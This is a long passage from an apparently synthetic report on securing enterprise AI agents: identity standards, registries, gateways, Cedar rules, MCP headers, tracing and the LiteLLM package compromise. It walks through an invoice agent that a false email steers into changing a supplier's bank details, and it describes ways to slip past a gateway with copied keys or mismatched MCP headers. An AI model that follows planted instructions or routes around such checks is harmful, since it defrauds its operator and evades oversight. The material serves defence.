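The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, hopes to show companies how to combine these pieces. It set out the idea in a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until 2 April. The centre would eventually publish a practice guide based on a working example built in its laboratories from commercial products.

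The paper asks which details are essential to an agent's identity and whether those details should be fixed or change with each task. It also asks how an organisation can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how the organisation can tie the agent's actions back to a person's authorisation.

Booth and colleagues favour existing standards over new ones. Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, they list SCIM, which automates creating, updating and deleting accounts across systems. Their project would first cover agents inside an organisation, such as office assistants, security agents and agents that write and deploy software. It would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it would not initially help a company whose customers send personal agents to its website.

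The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In one of them, *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), the digital identity software company SpruceID called for a unique identifier for every agent, identity data that includes the agent's owner and capabilities, and a chain of delegation that leads to a legally responsible person. Companies including Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson made similar requests in a separate NIST consultation on agent security, asking for unique credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so their agreement is not surprising.

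The centre has published a summary of the comments on its concept paper in an online resource hub. NIST also used the comments and conversations with companies for *Back to the Future*, which identifies five bad habits: sharing credentials with agents, using keys that last too long, granting overly broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too much on people to approve each step. People who get constant approval requests can start clicking "allow" without reading them. NIST concludes that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system operating the agent.

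A commenter on the post pointed out that an organisation can lose track of whether an agent is doing what someone originally asked for, even when every identity in the chain is known and every authorisation is valid. Identity standards alone don't solve that problem.

The project has moved slowly since then. NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series of posts in October. In November the centre was still soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis, and still described the demonstration as a potential project, so companies have no NIST practice guide yet. The project can be found under the name *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* at the NCCoE. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September executive order made the federal government's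 preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

### What existing registries list

The word "registry" covers two different things. Some registries are directories in which agents or their developers look up tools and other agents, much as people look up a business by trade. Others are inventories in which an employer keeps track of its own agents. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five designs, and only Microsoft's is mainly an inventory:

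| Design | What it lists | How a reader can check an entry |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | MCP servers | The publisher signs in through GitHub and, for a name based on a web domain, proves control of the domain |
| A2A agent cards | One agent's skills, address and sign-in methods, in a file that its operator publishes | The web certificate identifies the server that supplied the card |
| AGNTCY Agent Directory Service | Agents' skills and requirements, in records spread over many servers | A digital signature identifies the producer, and any change to the record changes its address |
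| NANDA Index | Facts about agents, in a decentralised index | Signed credentials back up the claims |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents in one organisation's directory | The organisation's administrators control the directory |

The MCP Registry lists tools, not agents. It stores descriptions, while the programs themselves are hosted on other sites, so a verified entry shows who published an MCP server but not whether the server is safe. Companies can keep a private copy limited to servers they have approved, which is probably the registry's best use for a security team.

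Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard that lets agents from different suppliers give each other tasks. An agent card lists what an agent can do and how other agents can sign in to it. The agent's operator writes the card, so a dishonest operator can write a false one. The web certificate confirms only which server the card came from.

AGNTCY computes each record's address from the record's contents, so the address works like a fingerprint. If someone alters the list of skills, the address no longer matches, and another server can't substitute a different version unnoticed. An ordinary company could use the same idea in its registry by storing a fingerprint of the invoice script in the version field. If the analyst edited the script without telling anyone, the next comparison would reveal the change.

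None of the four directories would have helped the security team find the invoice agent, because its owner had no reason to advertise it to other agents. The directories also contain little of the information an employer needs, such as an internal approval, a review date and the name of a person to call. They become useful when the company's agents start dealing with outside agents.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID combines a directory of agents with access rules and can manage an agent from creation to removal. Amazon and Google now also offer agent registries with their cloud platforms. These list the agents and tools that a customer's teams have built. Like Microsoft's registry, they can include agents that run elsewhere if somebody adds or connects them.

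### Why each supplier sees mainly its own agents

A supplier needs little extra work to keep a record of agents built on its own platform. When an employee builds an agent in Copilot Studio, for example, Microsoft already has to store the agent's settings, give it access and run it. If the employee builds the same agent on Amazon's platform, Amazon has that information. Microsoft learns of the agent only if the customer connects the two accounts, somebody registers the agent by hand, or the agent signs in through Microsoft's identity service.

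Suppliers also have a commercial reason to make registration easiest on their own platforms, since an agent's identity, permissions and history are tedious to move. A company that uses several platforms can therefore have several incomplete lists. If the invoice agent moves to Copilot Studio, uses a model on Amazon's platform and calls a tool on Google's, each supplier might hold a record of only one part. When the analyst deletes the agent in Copilot Studio, its key for Amazon's service may keep working.

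To combine the lists, a company needs more than an export button:

- An identifier that stays the same across platforms, or at least a table that matches each platform's identifier to the company's own.
- A common definition of an agent, so that one supplier's blueprint doesn't end up next to another's 2,000 copies.
- Fields with the same meaning. "Owner" may be the person who built the agent on one platform and the person who pays for it on another.
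- A rule for conflicts, such as trusting the platform for the version and the company's registry for the approval.
- Fast notice of changes, especially when an agent loses its access.

AGNTCY has started work on the common fields, with modules that convert descriptions of MCP servers and A2A agents into its own format. SCIM could synchronize the creation and deletion of agent accounts across systems. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft proposal, would divide the work among competing registrars and several registry operators, much as different companies sell and manage internet domain names. Agents with a hardware security chip would get the highest level of trust, and software-only agents could join at a lower level.

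Such a federation would mainly help organisations recognise each other's agents. Inside one company, a central registry that collects records from each platform is less elegant but much easier to build. The company can start with a nightly import and someone to resolve mismatches.

### Retiring agents

Agents are easier to create than to remove. If the analyst stopped using her script, forgot about it or changed jobs, the account and tokens would stay valid. Only about a fifth of organisations in the survey for Token Security were highly confident that they fully retire their agents.

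The compounding model of Canale and Soulis shows why the retirement rate matters so much. Besides the threshold for exponential growth, it gives the number of unapproved tools that remain when a company stays below that threshold. If *X*ₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, then

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ.

As before, δ is the monthly retirement rate, which includes abandoned tools, and σφ is the monthly reproduction rate. The last term adds the tools people make with their agents. *A*ₜ is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent, and ρ is how many tools each creates in a month.

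If δ is larger than σφ and all *N* employees eventually use such agents, the number settles at

ρ*N*/(δ − σφ).

Canale and Soulis use a rate of 0.5 new tools per user a month. Each month, existing tools also create new ones equal to 10% of their number, and 15% of existing tools are retired. The total levels off at 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10), or 10 unapproved tools per employee. A company of 1,000 people would then have 10,000 tools. Each month, people would create 500 tools and existing tools would create 1,000, while 1,500 would be retired.

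Canale and Soulis chose these parameters only to show how the model behaves. The assumption that every employee uses an unapproved agent is also extreme. If a fifth did, the same formula would give two tools per employee.

The model is more useful for showing how sensitive the outcome is to the rates at which tools are created and retired. With a retirement rate of 0.05, below the reproduction rate, the number of tools would eventually grow by about 5% a month and double every 14 months. At 0.15 it would level off at ten tools per employee, ten times the level Canale and Soulis calculate for ordinary shadow IT. At 0.20 it would level off at five. Halving the number of tools people create would have the same effect as raising the retirement rate from 0.15 to 0.20. A company can therefore gain as much from offering approved tools that people want as from finding and removing unapproved ones.

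The model makes two simplifications that matter for a registry. It treats an abandoned tool as gone, but an abandoned agent may still have a working token, and one on a schedule may still be running. It also removes a tool from the unapproved stock once a company approves it, but an approved agent can go on creating scripts and automations that nobody has approved. The registry should therefore record whether an agent may create other tools, and give each tool it creates its own entry.

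Giving each registration an end date ensures that a forgotten agent loses its access. If the analyst doesn't renew the invoice agent by 7 December 2027, the login service should stop issuing tokens to it. A warning a few weeks earlier would give the company time to find out whether its suppliers depend on the agent. Once the agent expires, the team has to disable the database account, revoke the mail permission, delete any keys for the model provider, remove the daily schedule and check whether the agent created anything else. Expiry dates don't disable copied keys or personal accounts, so discovery has to continue after the registry is in place.

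The registry should keep a retired agent's record, marked as retired, and never give its identifier to another agent. An investigator who finds agent-0147 in a two-year-old log will need to know what it was.

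## Routing agents' actions through a gateway

The invoice agent now has a registry record and its own account in the finance database. A gateway can also block a harmful request before it reaches the database, but only if the agent has no other route there.

### Complete mediation

The idea of forcing every action through a security check is much older than AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a "reference monitor", a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough to test thoroughly. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included the first requirement among eight design principles. They called it "complete mediation", meaning that the system must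 check every access to every object. Another of their principles is to deny access by default, so that somebody must justify each permission.

To get around a gateway, an agent needs a credential that the database accepts and a network route to the database. The company should take away both where it can.

The credential matters more. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use something. The analyst's copied database key works much like this, except that anyone can copy it. As long as her script contains the key, it can bypass the gateway. The gateway should therefore hold the database credential, and the agent should hold only a gateway credential that the database would reject.

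This is awkward to arrange on a laptop, because the script runs under the analyst's account and can read any file she can. She still needs the database for her monthly reports, so the team could give her reporting spreadsheet a new key that only reads the tables she reports on, and require her to sign in with a second factor to change a record. An agent that copied the new key could still read those tables but couldn't change anything.

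Restricting network access is simpler. If the database accepts connections only from the gateway and a few named servers, a key that somebody copied two years ago no longer works from a laptop. The restriction also keeps out agents that the security team has never found, and their failed connections can help the team find them. But it will break forgotten scripts that the business depends on, so the team should log unexpected connections for a few weeks before refusing them.

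Anderson's other two requirements, that the mechanism resist tampering and be simple enough to test, also affect the design. A gateway that runs on the laptop under the analyst's account is easy to tamper with, because the agent has the same permissions. Each extra feature makes a gateway harder to test, and commercial products now combine access checks with spending limits, content filters and connectors for many other services.

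### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the company has rewritten the invoice script to use the gateway when the false email arrives. The model again returns three tool calls: look up the supplier, replace its account number and enter an invoice for £18,400. The third call goes through these steps:

1. Authenticate. The script sends the request with a token that names agent-0147. The gateway checks the token's signature and expiry time, and confirms that the login service issued it for this gateway.
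2. Look up the record. The registry lists agent-0147 as active, with invoice entry among its tools. The gateway would refuse an unlisted or suspended agent here.
3. Check the rule. The gateway compares the tool and its inputs with the company's rules. The second call, to change the account number, failed at this step because no rule permits it.
4. Allow, refuse or ask. The agent may enter invoices of up to £10,000 by itself, so the gateway holds this one and asks the head of accounts.
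5. Attach a credential. Once she approves, the gateway obtains a token that can only create invoices and expires within minutes. This replaces the agent's own token.
6. Forward. The gateway sends the request to the finance system and returns the result to the script.
7. Log. The gateway records the agent, tool, inputs, rule, approver, result and time. It logs refusals too.

Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule like the one in step 4 a prescript, because it creates an opportunity for human judgment before access. The quality of that judgment depends on what the person can see. A request to enter £18,400 for a regular supplier looks ordinary. If the message adds that the agent tried to change the supplier's bank details two seconds earlier, the head of accounts will probably phone to check.

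### A sample rule

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed and uses in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. This rule for the invoice agent follows the pattern of the examples in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

```
// agent-0147 may enter invoices of up to £10,000
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
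  action == AgentCore::Action::"CreateInvoice",
  resource
)
when
{
  principal.hasTag("agent_id") &&
  principal.getTag("agent_id") == "agent-0147" &&
  context.input.amountPence <= 1000000
};
```

AgentCore's gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, so the company needs a rule to permit supplier lookups but doesn't need one to block changes to supplier records.

The agent's identifier comes from the signed token, which the model can't alter. The amount comes from the model's tool call, so the rule can cap it but can't confirm that it matches the invoice.

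Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so the company has to build the approval step itself. For example, it could add a second rule that permits larger amounts when the token contains proof of approval.

AgentCore also gives the agent a tool list that leaves out any tool the rules would always deny. The model then has no description of a tool for changing supplier records, so it is less likely to produce a call to one.

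Rules can be wrong in ways that people overlook. In one of AWS's examples, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition that limits the block to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. AWS's analysis tool converts the rules into logical formulas and reports that the new version is more permissive. It can also find rules that contradict each other or can never apply. It can't detect an extra zero typed by mistake, because a limit of £100,000 is just as consistent as one of £10,000.

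### Permitted calls can still be wrong

The sample rule would allow payment of a false £9,800 invoice from a supplier that delivered nothing, because the right agent would be calling the right tool with an amount below the limit. The gateway can check those three things, but it has no information about whether the goods arrived.

An attacker could also split the £18,400 into two invoices of £9,200. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, which is partly why its rules can be analysed. So to limit the agent's daily total, the gateway would have to keep a running sum and supply it to Cedar with each request.

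Tools that are safe separately can cause harm when combined. An agent that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages outside the company can leak the data if a stranger hides an instruction in that text. Amazon's internal registry scans agents' configurations for this combination, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that promotes MCP. The invoice agent reads suppliers' bank details and strangers' emails, so the company should consider the risk carefully before letting it send email.

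Suppliers also offer checks on content. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced filters that look for prompt injection and sensitive data in tool inputs and outputs. Unlike a fixed spending limit, these filters have to estimate whether text contains either. They may well catch a crude command to ignore all earlier instructions, but they could miss the false invoice, which contains an ordinary-looking notice of new bank details that experienced clerks also fall for.

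In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues raise the possibility of giving the gateway more context. They ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent assembles from several sources. A statement of intent would help an investigator later, but it is weaker protection while the agent is acting, because a model that has followed an attacker's instruction could describe the change as a routine update. For the invoice agent, a low spending limit and no access to supplier records are more dependable than any attempt to judge its reasons.

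### Where to put the checkpoint

A company can check agents' actions in at least five places:

| Checkpoint | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | The instruction, the documents sent to the model and the tool calls it returns | Whether the program carried out those calls, and agents that use another model account |
| MCP tool calls | The agent, tool, inputs and result | The instruction behind the call, and anything the agent does without MCP |
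| Outgoing network traffic | Destinations, and content if the company decrypts it | Actions inside a laptop or between internal systems, and agents in a supplier's cloud |
| Endpoint | Programs, commands and files on a managed device | Agents that run elsewhere |
| Target application | Every request to that application, whoever sends it | The instruction, and actions in other applications |

Model gateways and MCP gateways are easy to confuse because suppliers call both "AI gateways". The ride-hailing company Uber runs both. By 2024, its model gateway was handling 16 million queries a month from about 30 teams, according to the software company Speakeasy. A separate MCP gateway checks what agents do with Uber's internal services.

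For the invoice agent, the false email and the proposed change of account number appear together at the model gateway, so that is the best place to notice that one caused the other. But the analyst originally paid for her model through a personal account, and a script that uses a personal account never contacts the company's model gateway.

An MCP gateway would have missed the original script too, because it read mail and queried the database directly. Somebody has to rewrite such scripts to call tools through the gateway. A gateway also misses much of what coding agents do, because they edit files and run commands on the laptop, where only an endpoint control can stop them.

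In May 2026, Microsoft promised policies to limit what agents on managed computers may do. Its Global Secure Access can also factor the user's sign-in risk and the device's condition into decisions about access to web and AI services. These controls usefully limit where agents can connect, but an agent allowed to connect to an accounting service could use that connection either to look up a record or to make a payment.

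The target application is the strongest checkpoint for its own data, because every request for that data ends there. If agent-0147's database account has no permission to edit supplier records, the edit fails whether the request comes through the gateway, from the laptop or from a thief with a stolen token. But each application has its own settings, and many offer only "read" and "write" permissions. A gateway can add a £10,000 limit that the finance system doesn't support and apply one set of rules to many applications. A company with limited time should first tighten permissions in the few systems where a wrong action would do serious damage, then add the gateway.

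### What the current MCP rules require

Until July 2026, a gateway had to open and interpret the body of each MCP message to distinguish listing tools from transferring money. *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, by the network security company Tigera, explains that this was because every MCP operation arrived at the same web address as the same type of request.

The revision of 28 July requires two extra lines at the top of each request sent over the web. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

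```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_invoice
```

According to the maintainers' release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), gateways can now route and authorise requests using these headers alone. The headers are enough to enforce a rule about which tools an agent may use. A gateway must still read the request body to enforce a rule about amounts, unless the tool's developer has marked the amount to be copied into its own header.

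If a gateway checks only the headers, a compromised agent could get past it by putting `find_supplier` in the header and `update_supplier` in the body. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists an error for requests whose headers and body don't match, and an MCP server that follows the new version would reject this one. A server on an older version might ignore the header and change the record. The gateway should read the body itself for tools that can do serious harm.

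The same revision removed sessions, in which an agent and a server agreed on terms at the start and referred back to them later. Each request is now self-contained, and an agent that uses MCP's authorisation system must include its token every time. This makes it natural to check permission at each call, a check that was missing in the Australian Signals Directorate's customer-support scenario.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Its rules cover servers that agents reach over the web. A server running as a local program on the analyst's laptop should instead take its credentials from its "environment", meaning settings on that computer, which other programs under her account can often read. A local server can therefore give an agent both the credential and the route it needs to avoid the gateway, so companies should use remote servers for sensitive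 systems.

The rules for web-based servers suit a gateway better. An agent must request a token for one server, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing the agent's token to another service, so a gateway that acts as an MCP server has to obtain a separate token for the finance system, as in step 5.

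The developer decides how the gateway obtains that token on behalf of a particular person. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) says that every company improvises at this point, and mentions an open request for the standard to support token exchange. Two gateways can therefore both follow the rules and leave very different records. One may log in to the finance system as agent-0147 acting for the analyst, and the other only as "gateway".

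A gateway with its own access to many services can also become a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. If the analyst has already let the gateway read her mail, an attacker can register a new program with the gateway, and the mail service won't prompt her for consent again because it recognises the gateway. The MCP rules therefore require a server that forwards requests under one fixed identity to get the user's consent for each newly registered program.

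The July revision also tightened checks on login services. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and notes that all apply established OAuth practice. A company that already manages OAuth well has most of the necessary skills.

### Gateways from the cloud suppliers

Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's gateways all connect agents to tools and apply central rules, but each reaches only certain agents and tools.

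Amazon's rule system became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Security teams can write rules without touching the agent's code, or describe a rule in English and have software translate it into the policy language Cedar. AWS describes its gateway as a checkpoint that the language model can't circumvent, but this holds only for tool traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent with a database key and a direct connection can bypass it, so the customer still has to ensure that all of the agent's actions go through the gateway.

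Google's gateway looks up agents and tools in Google's agent registry and by default blocks any tool server that isn't listed, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*. Administrators can first run its permission checks in an audit-only mode to see what they would block. The gateway controls outgoing requests from agents on two of Google's platforms. It can also handle calls to agents and tools on Google Cloud from programs running elsewhere, such as Claude Code, but Google's standard identity-based permissions don't apply to those incoming calls. The analyst's script could call her finance database from her laptop without going through the gateway.

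Microsoft's *Govern MCP tools by using an AI gateway (preview)* describes several gaps in the gateway for Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. The gateway covers only new MCP tools that developers create in the Foundry portal and that don't use Microsoft's managed sign-in. Tools that existed before a company connected the gateway keep calling their servers directly until someone recreates them. The gateway doesn't support some tools, including Foundry's own SharePoint tool. It also doesn't log tool traces, so an investigator needs the MCP server's own logs for the details of a call.

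A company could therefore switch on this gateway and see traffic in its charts while most of the company's older tools still bypass it. Microsoft recommends checking in each tool's settings that its address is the gateway's. This check takes a minute per tool and should be part of any installation.

In August 2026 Microsoft also released a preview of a dedicated AI gateway within Azure API Management, its service for controlling access to programs' interfaces. The gateway connects to models from several suppliers and has connectors for more than a thousand online applications. InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026) notes as a weakness that each access key works for every model and tool on the gateway. Microsoft recommends one key per application, which makes it easier to cancel a leaked key but doesn't limit what a thief can reach before then.

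InfoQ also describes a rival product from Databricks, a data platform company. It routes coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex through Databricks' model service and can enforce hard spending caps. Much of it is still in beta.

### DoorDash's and Uber's gateways

*How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a working gateway. Before DoorDash built it, each team wrote its own sign-in code, stored its own secrets and kept its own logs. More than 30 agents and services now use the gateway to reach more than 200 MCP servers, making millions of tool calls a week on behalf of thousands of employees.

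Agents that act through the gateway don't hold raw credentials. When a tool acts as a particular employee, such as by filing a ticket in her name, the gateway stores her permission in encrypted form and ties it to one agent and one service. If she hasn't granted permission yet, the gateway can pause the call, prompt her to connect her account and then resume. Automated jobs use short-lived credentials that belong to a team, so they don't need to run under anyone's personal account.

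DoorDash also limits which tools agents can find. An outside supplier's MCP server may offer hundreds of tools when a job needs five, so the gateway assembles small bundles from several servers, such as one for software developers. Kodwani and Vlasov report that shorter lists are safer and confuse models less. They give no measurements of the effect on confusion, but it is plausible because a model with fewer tools has fewer wrong ones to pick.

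They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that teams "will go direct" unless they find the gateway easier than copying a secret and connecting directly. This suggests that direct connections remain possible for at least some tools. People use the gateway heavily, with millions of calls, but that count doesn't measure its share of all calls.

Uber's gateway works at a similar scale. The company's agents carry out more than 60,000 runs a week, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, an account of a talk by two Uber managers. If each run made 40 tool calls, the agents would make 2.4 million calls a week, or about four a second on average.

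Uber had more than 10,000 internal services, too many to connect to agents by hand. Its gateway uses a language model to turn each service's technical definition into a description agents can use, and the service's owner decides which functions to expose. Software scans each change for security problems before it takes effect. The gateway strips personal information from tools' results, blocks agents from changing data in critical services and applies stricter checks to outside suppliers' servers.

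The Foundation describes the gateway as sitting between every agent and every service at Uber. The same article says that coding agents can add local MCP servers with a command-line tool, but not whether calls to those servers pass through the gateway. Both accounts come from people with reasons to present the projects well, and neither reports an attempt to bypass the gateway.

### Delay

Each check takes time. If a task makes *n* calls one after another and the gateway adds *d* seconds to each, the task takes *nd* seconds longer. With 40 calls and 50 milliseconds per call, that is

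40 × 0.05 = 2 seconds.

If a gateway adds 50 milliseconds to each call, a task with 40 calls takes 2 seconds longer. Few people would notice this when the task already takes several minutes because the model needs a few seconds for each response. A script that makes 2,000 quick database lookups would take 100 seconds longer, which might double its running time. Content filters that use a language model can be much slower. At half a second per call, they would add 20 seconds to the 40-call task, and asking a person to approve an action can add an hour.

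Averages also hide occasional slow calls. If one call in a hundred stalls for several seconds, a 40-call task has about a 33% chance of at least one stall (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

The 50-millisecond delay is an assumption, because the suppliers and companies above give no measured figure. Kodwani and Vlasov say DoorDash's gateway records a breakdown of the delay for every call, but they don't publish it. AWS's rule system can process thousands of requests per second, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. That figure measures capacity, and a gateway with high capacity may still delay each request by 50 milliseconds. Uber's four calls a second would need far less capacity, although traffic comes in bursts. A buyer should time the same calls with and without the gateway, and compare the slowest 1% as well as the average.

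### When the gateway stops working

A gateway with 99.9% availability is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The gateway may also depend on the login service and the registry. If each of the three is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three are up at once about 99.7% of the time (0.999³), which means about 130 minutes of downtime a month.

During an outage, a gateway can fail closed, which stops every agent, or fail open, which lets agents carry on unchecked. Failing closed is an easy choice for an invoice agent that runs for 40 seconds each morning and can try again an hour later. The choice is harder for an agent that answers customers all day, because its owner will press for the gateway to fail open.

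Under complete mediation, if the gateway holds the only credentials, agents can't work without it, so the gateway as a whole can't fail open. The company can still choose what happens when one part fails. If the content filter goes down, for example, the company might let supplier lookups continue unfiltered but hold new invoices. Attackers have a reason to overload any part that fails open.

A gateway that stores a local copy of registry records can keep working during a short registry outage. But if the copy can be five minutes old, a suspended agent may keep its access for five minutes. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 against relying on remembered results of earlier checks. A company can reduce the risk by sending suspensions to the gateway immediately and using the local copy for everything else.

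Interrupted calls can also cause duplicate actions. Suppose the finance system enters an invoice, but the gateway fails before it can send confirmation to the script. Under the July rules, an agent that loses a response must resend the call as a new request with a new number, so the finance system could enter the invoice twice. To prevent this, the finance system should check for duplicates using the supplier's invoice number. Adolph White Jr., an enterprise AI architect quoted by InfoQ, asked whether Microsoft's new gateway keeps an unfinished run's work for review or simply retries. InfoQ's report doesn't include an answer. The gateway is also still in preview, with no guarantee of availability, so companies shouldn't put important agents behind it yet.

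### The gateway as a target

One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is to minimize the machinery that all users share, because a fault in it affects everyone. This counts against a central gateway. A gateway that removes credentials from 200 agents stores those credentials in one place, so anyone who breaks into it may be able to act as any of those agents.

In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source package that connects programs to many companies' language models and can also run as a gateway. The malicious code searched the computers it was installed on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent what it found to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security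 scanner they used to check their software.

According to the security company Trend Micro, people noticed the malware because a fault made it start endless copies of a process, which crashed the computers it ran on. A better-written version might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. An NHS cyber alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, lists the quarantine time as 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 that day to check which version they received. A company deciding which computers to inspect should use the longest of these periods.

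People who installed the LiteLLM package without specifying a version were exposed, whether or not they used it as a gateway. So were people whose other agent software installed it for them. LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-to-run bundle, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components. An unapproved script on an analyst's laptop could easily have installed the package, and a team that didn't know about the script wouldn't have known to replace its keys.

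LiteLLM responded by isolating the stages of its release process and signing its gateway images, so that customers can verify where an image came from. A customer can take several precautions of its own:

- Fix the version of the gateway and its components, verify the signature and wait a few days before installing a routine update. Urgent security fixes are an exception.
- Allow the gateway to connect only to the services it needs. The LiteLLM malware had to send stolen secrets to an unfamiliar address, and a gateway with a short list of permitted destinations would have blocked that.
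- Replace stored passwords with tokens that expire within minutes, and list every long-lived secret that remains, so that the team can change them all in an afternoon.
- Run separate gateways for internal agents and for those that deal with the public, as DoorDash does, so that a break-in from the internet doesn't expose internal tools.
- Copy the gateway's log to a system that the gateway itself can't alter.

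The finance database should also enforce its own limits on each agent's account. With those limits, an intruder in the gateway could enter false invoices as agent-0147 but couldn't use that account to change a supplier's bank details. If another agent behind the same gateway had that permission, the intruder could use its credential instead, so the company would be wise to leave such changes to a person who signs in to the finance system directly.

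## Watching and stopping agents while they act

A gateway's log shows which tool calls an agent made. To find out what led to a harmful call, the security team needs a trace, the linked record of one task from instruction to result. To limit the damage, a person or an automated system also has to notice the call and stop the agent in time.

### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry, the standard for exporting events from software, now has conventions for language models and agents. A trace in this format consists of spans, each of which records one operation with its start and end times. An `invoke_agent` span covers one run of an agent, a `chat` span covers one request to the model and its response, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the agent itself, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions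 for generative client AI spans* describes model requests and tool calls. The main fields are:

| Part of the trace | Field | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, if available |
| Instruction and documents | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` | Yes, if available |
| Model's response | `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
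| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Yes, if available |
| Tool's inputs and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Person and credential | No field on the tool call | No |

All the spans in a task share a trace identifier, and each span also identifies the one that started it. Each tool call has its own identifier, which appears in the model's response, on the tool span and on the result returned to the model. If the agent reaches the tool through MCP, it can put the trace identifier in the request's `_meta` field, according to Model Context Protocol. The MCP server can then log the same identifier, so an investigator can match the server's log to the agent's trace.

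OpenTelemetry leaves instructions, inputs and outputs out of traces by default because they are sensitive and often large. For production systems where that is a concern, it recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Microsoft similarly keeps the text of Copilot conversations out of its audit log.

The company itself has to add the person and the credential, both of which it can copy from the agent's token. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording twelve fields for each event, including an approval identifier and the state of the affected record before and after the action. The earlier state is especially useful because the company can't restore an overwritten value, such as an old account number, without a saved copy.

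The conventions are still changing. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway seller TrueFoundry. A company should record which version its software uses, because an alert rule that searches for a renamed field will silently stop working.

### Tracing the false invoice

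Suppose agent-0147 had been recording full traces, but still had permission to change supplier records, when the false email arrived. Its trace would contain these spans:

| Span | Content |
|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | agent-0147, script 1.3, started at 9:10 |
| `chat` | Input: the instruction to record the day's invoices, and the email. Output: call 1, look up the supplier |
| `execute_tool find_supplier` | Call 1. Result: the supplier's record, with an account number ending in 4417 |
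| `chat` | Output: call 2, change the account number to one ending in 9032 |
| `execute_tool update_supplier` | Call 2. Result: record changed |
| `chat` | Output: call 3, enter an invoice for £18,400 |
| `execute_tool create_invoice` | Call 3. Result: invoice entered |
| `chat` | Output: "1 invoice recorded" |

An investigator would start with the changed record and work backwards. Call 2 made the change, and that call came from the second model response. The investigator would then search the earlier spans for the number ending in 9032. It appears in the email, below the payment terms, but not in the analyst's instruction or the supplier's record. The search would take a few minutes and show that the analyst was not responsible.

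With the default settings, the trace would show only that the agent called `update_supplier` after `find_supplier`. That is still suspicious for an agent meant to record invoices, but the trace would not include the new number or its source.

If the analyst had split the job between two agents, both would need to write to the same trace. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises giving each agent a distinct name and having the calling agent record the handover.

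### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

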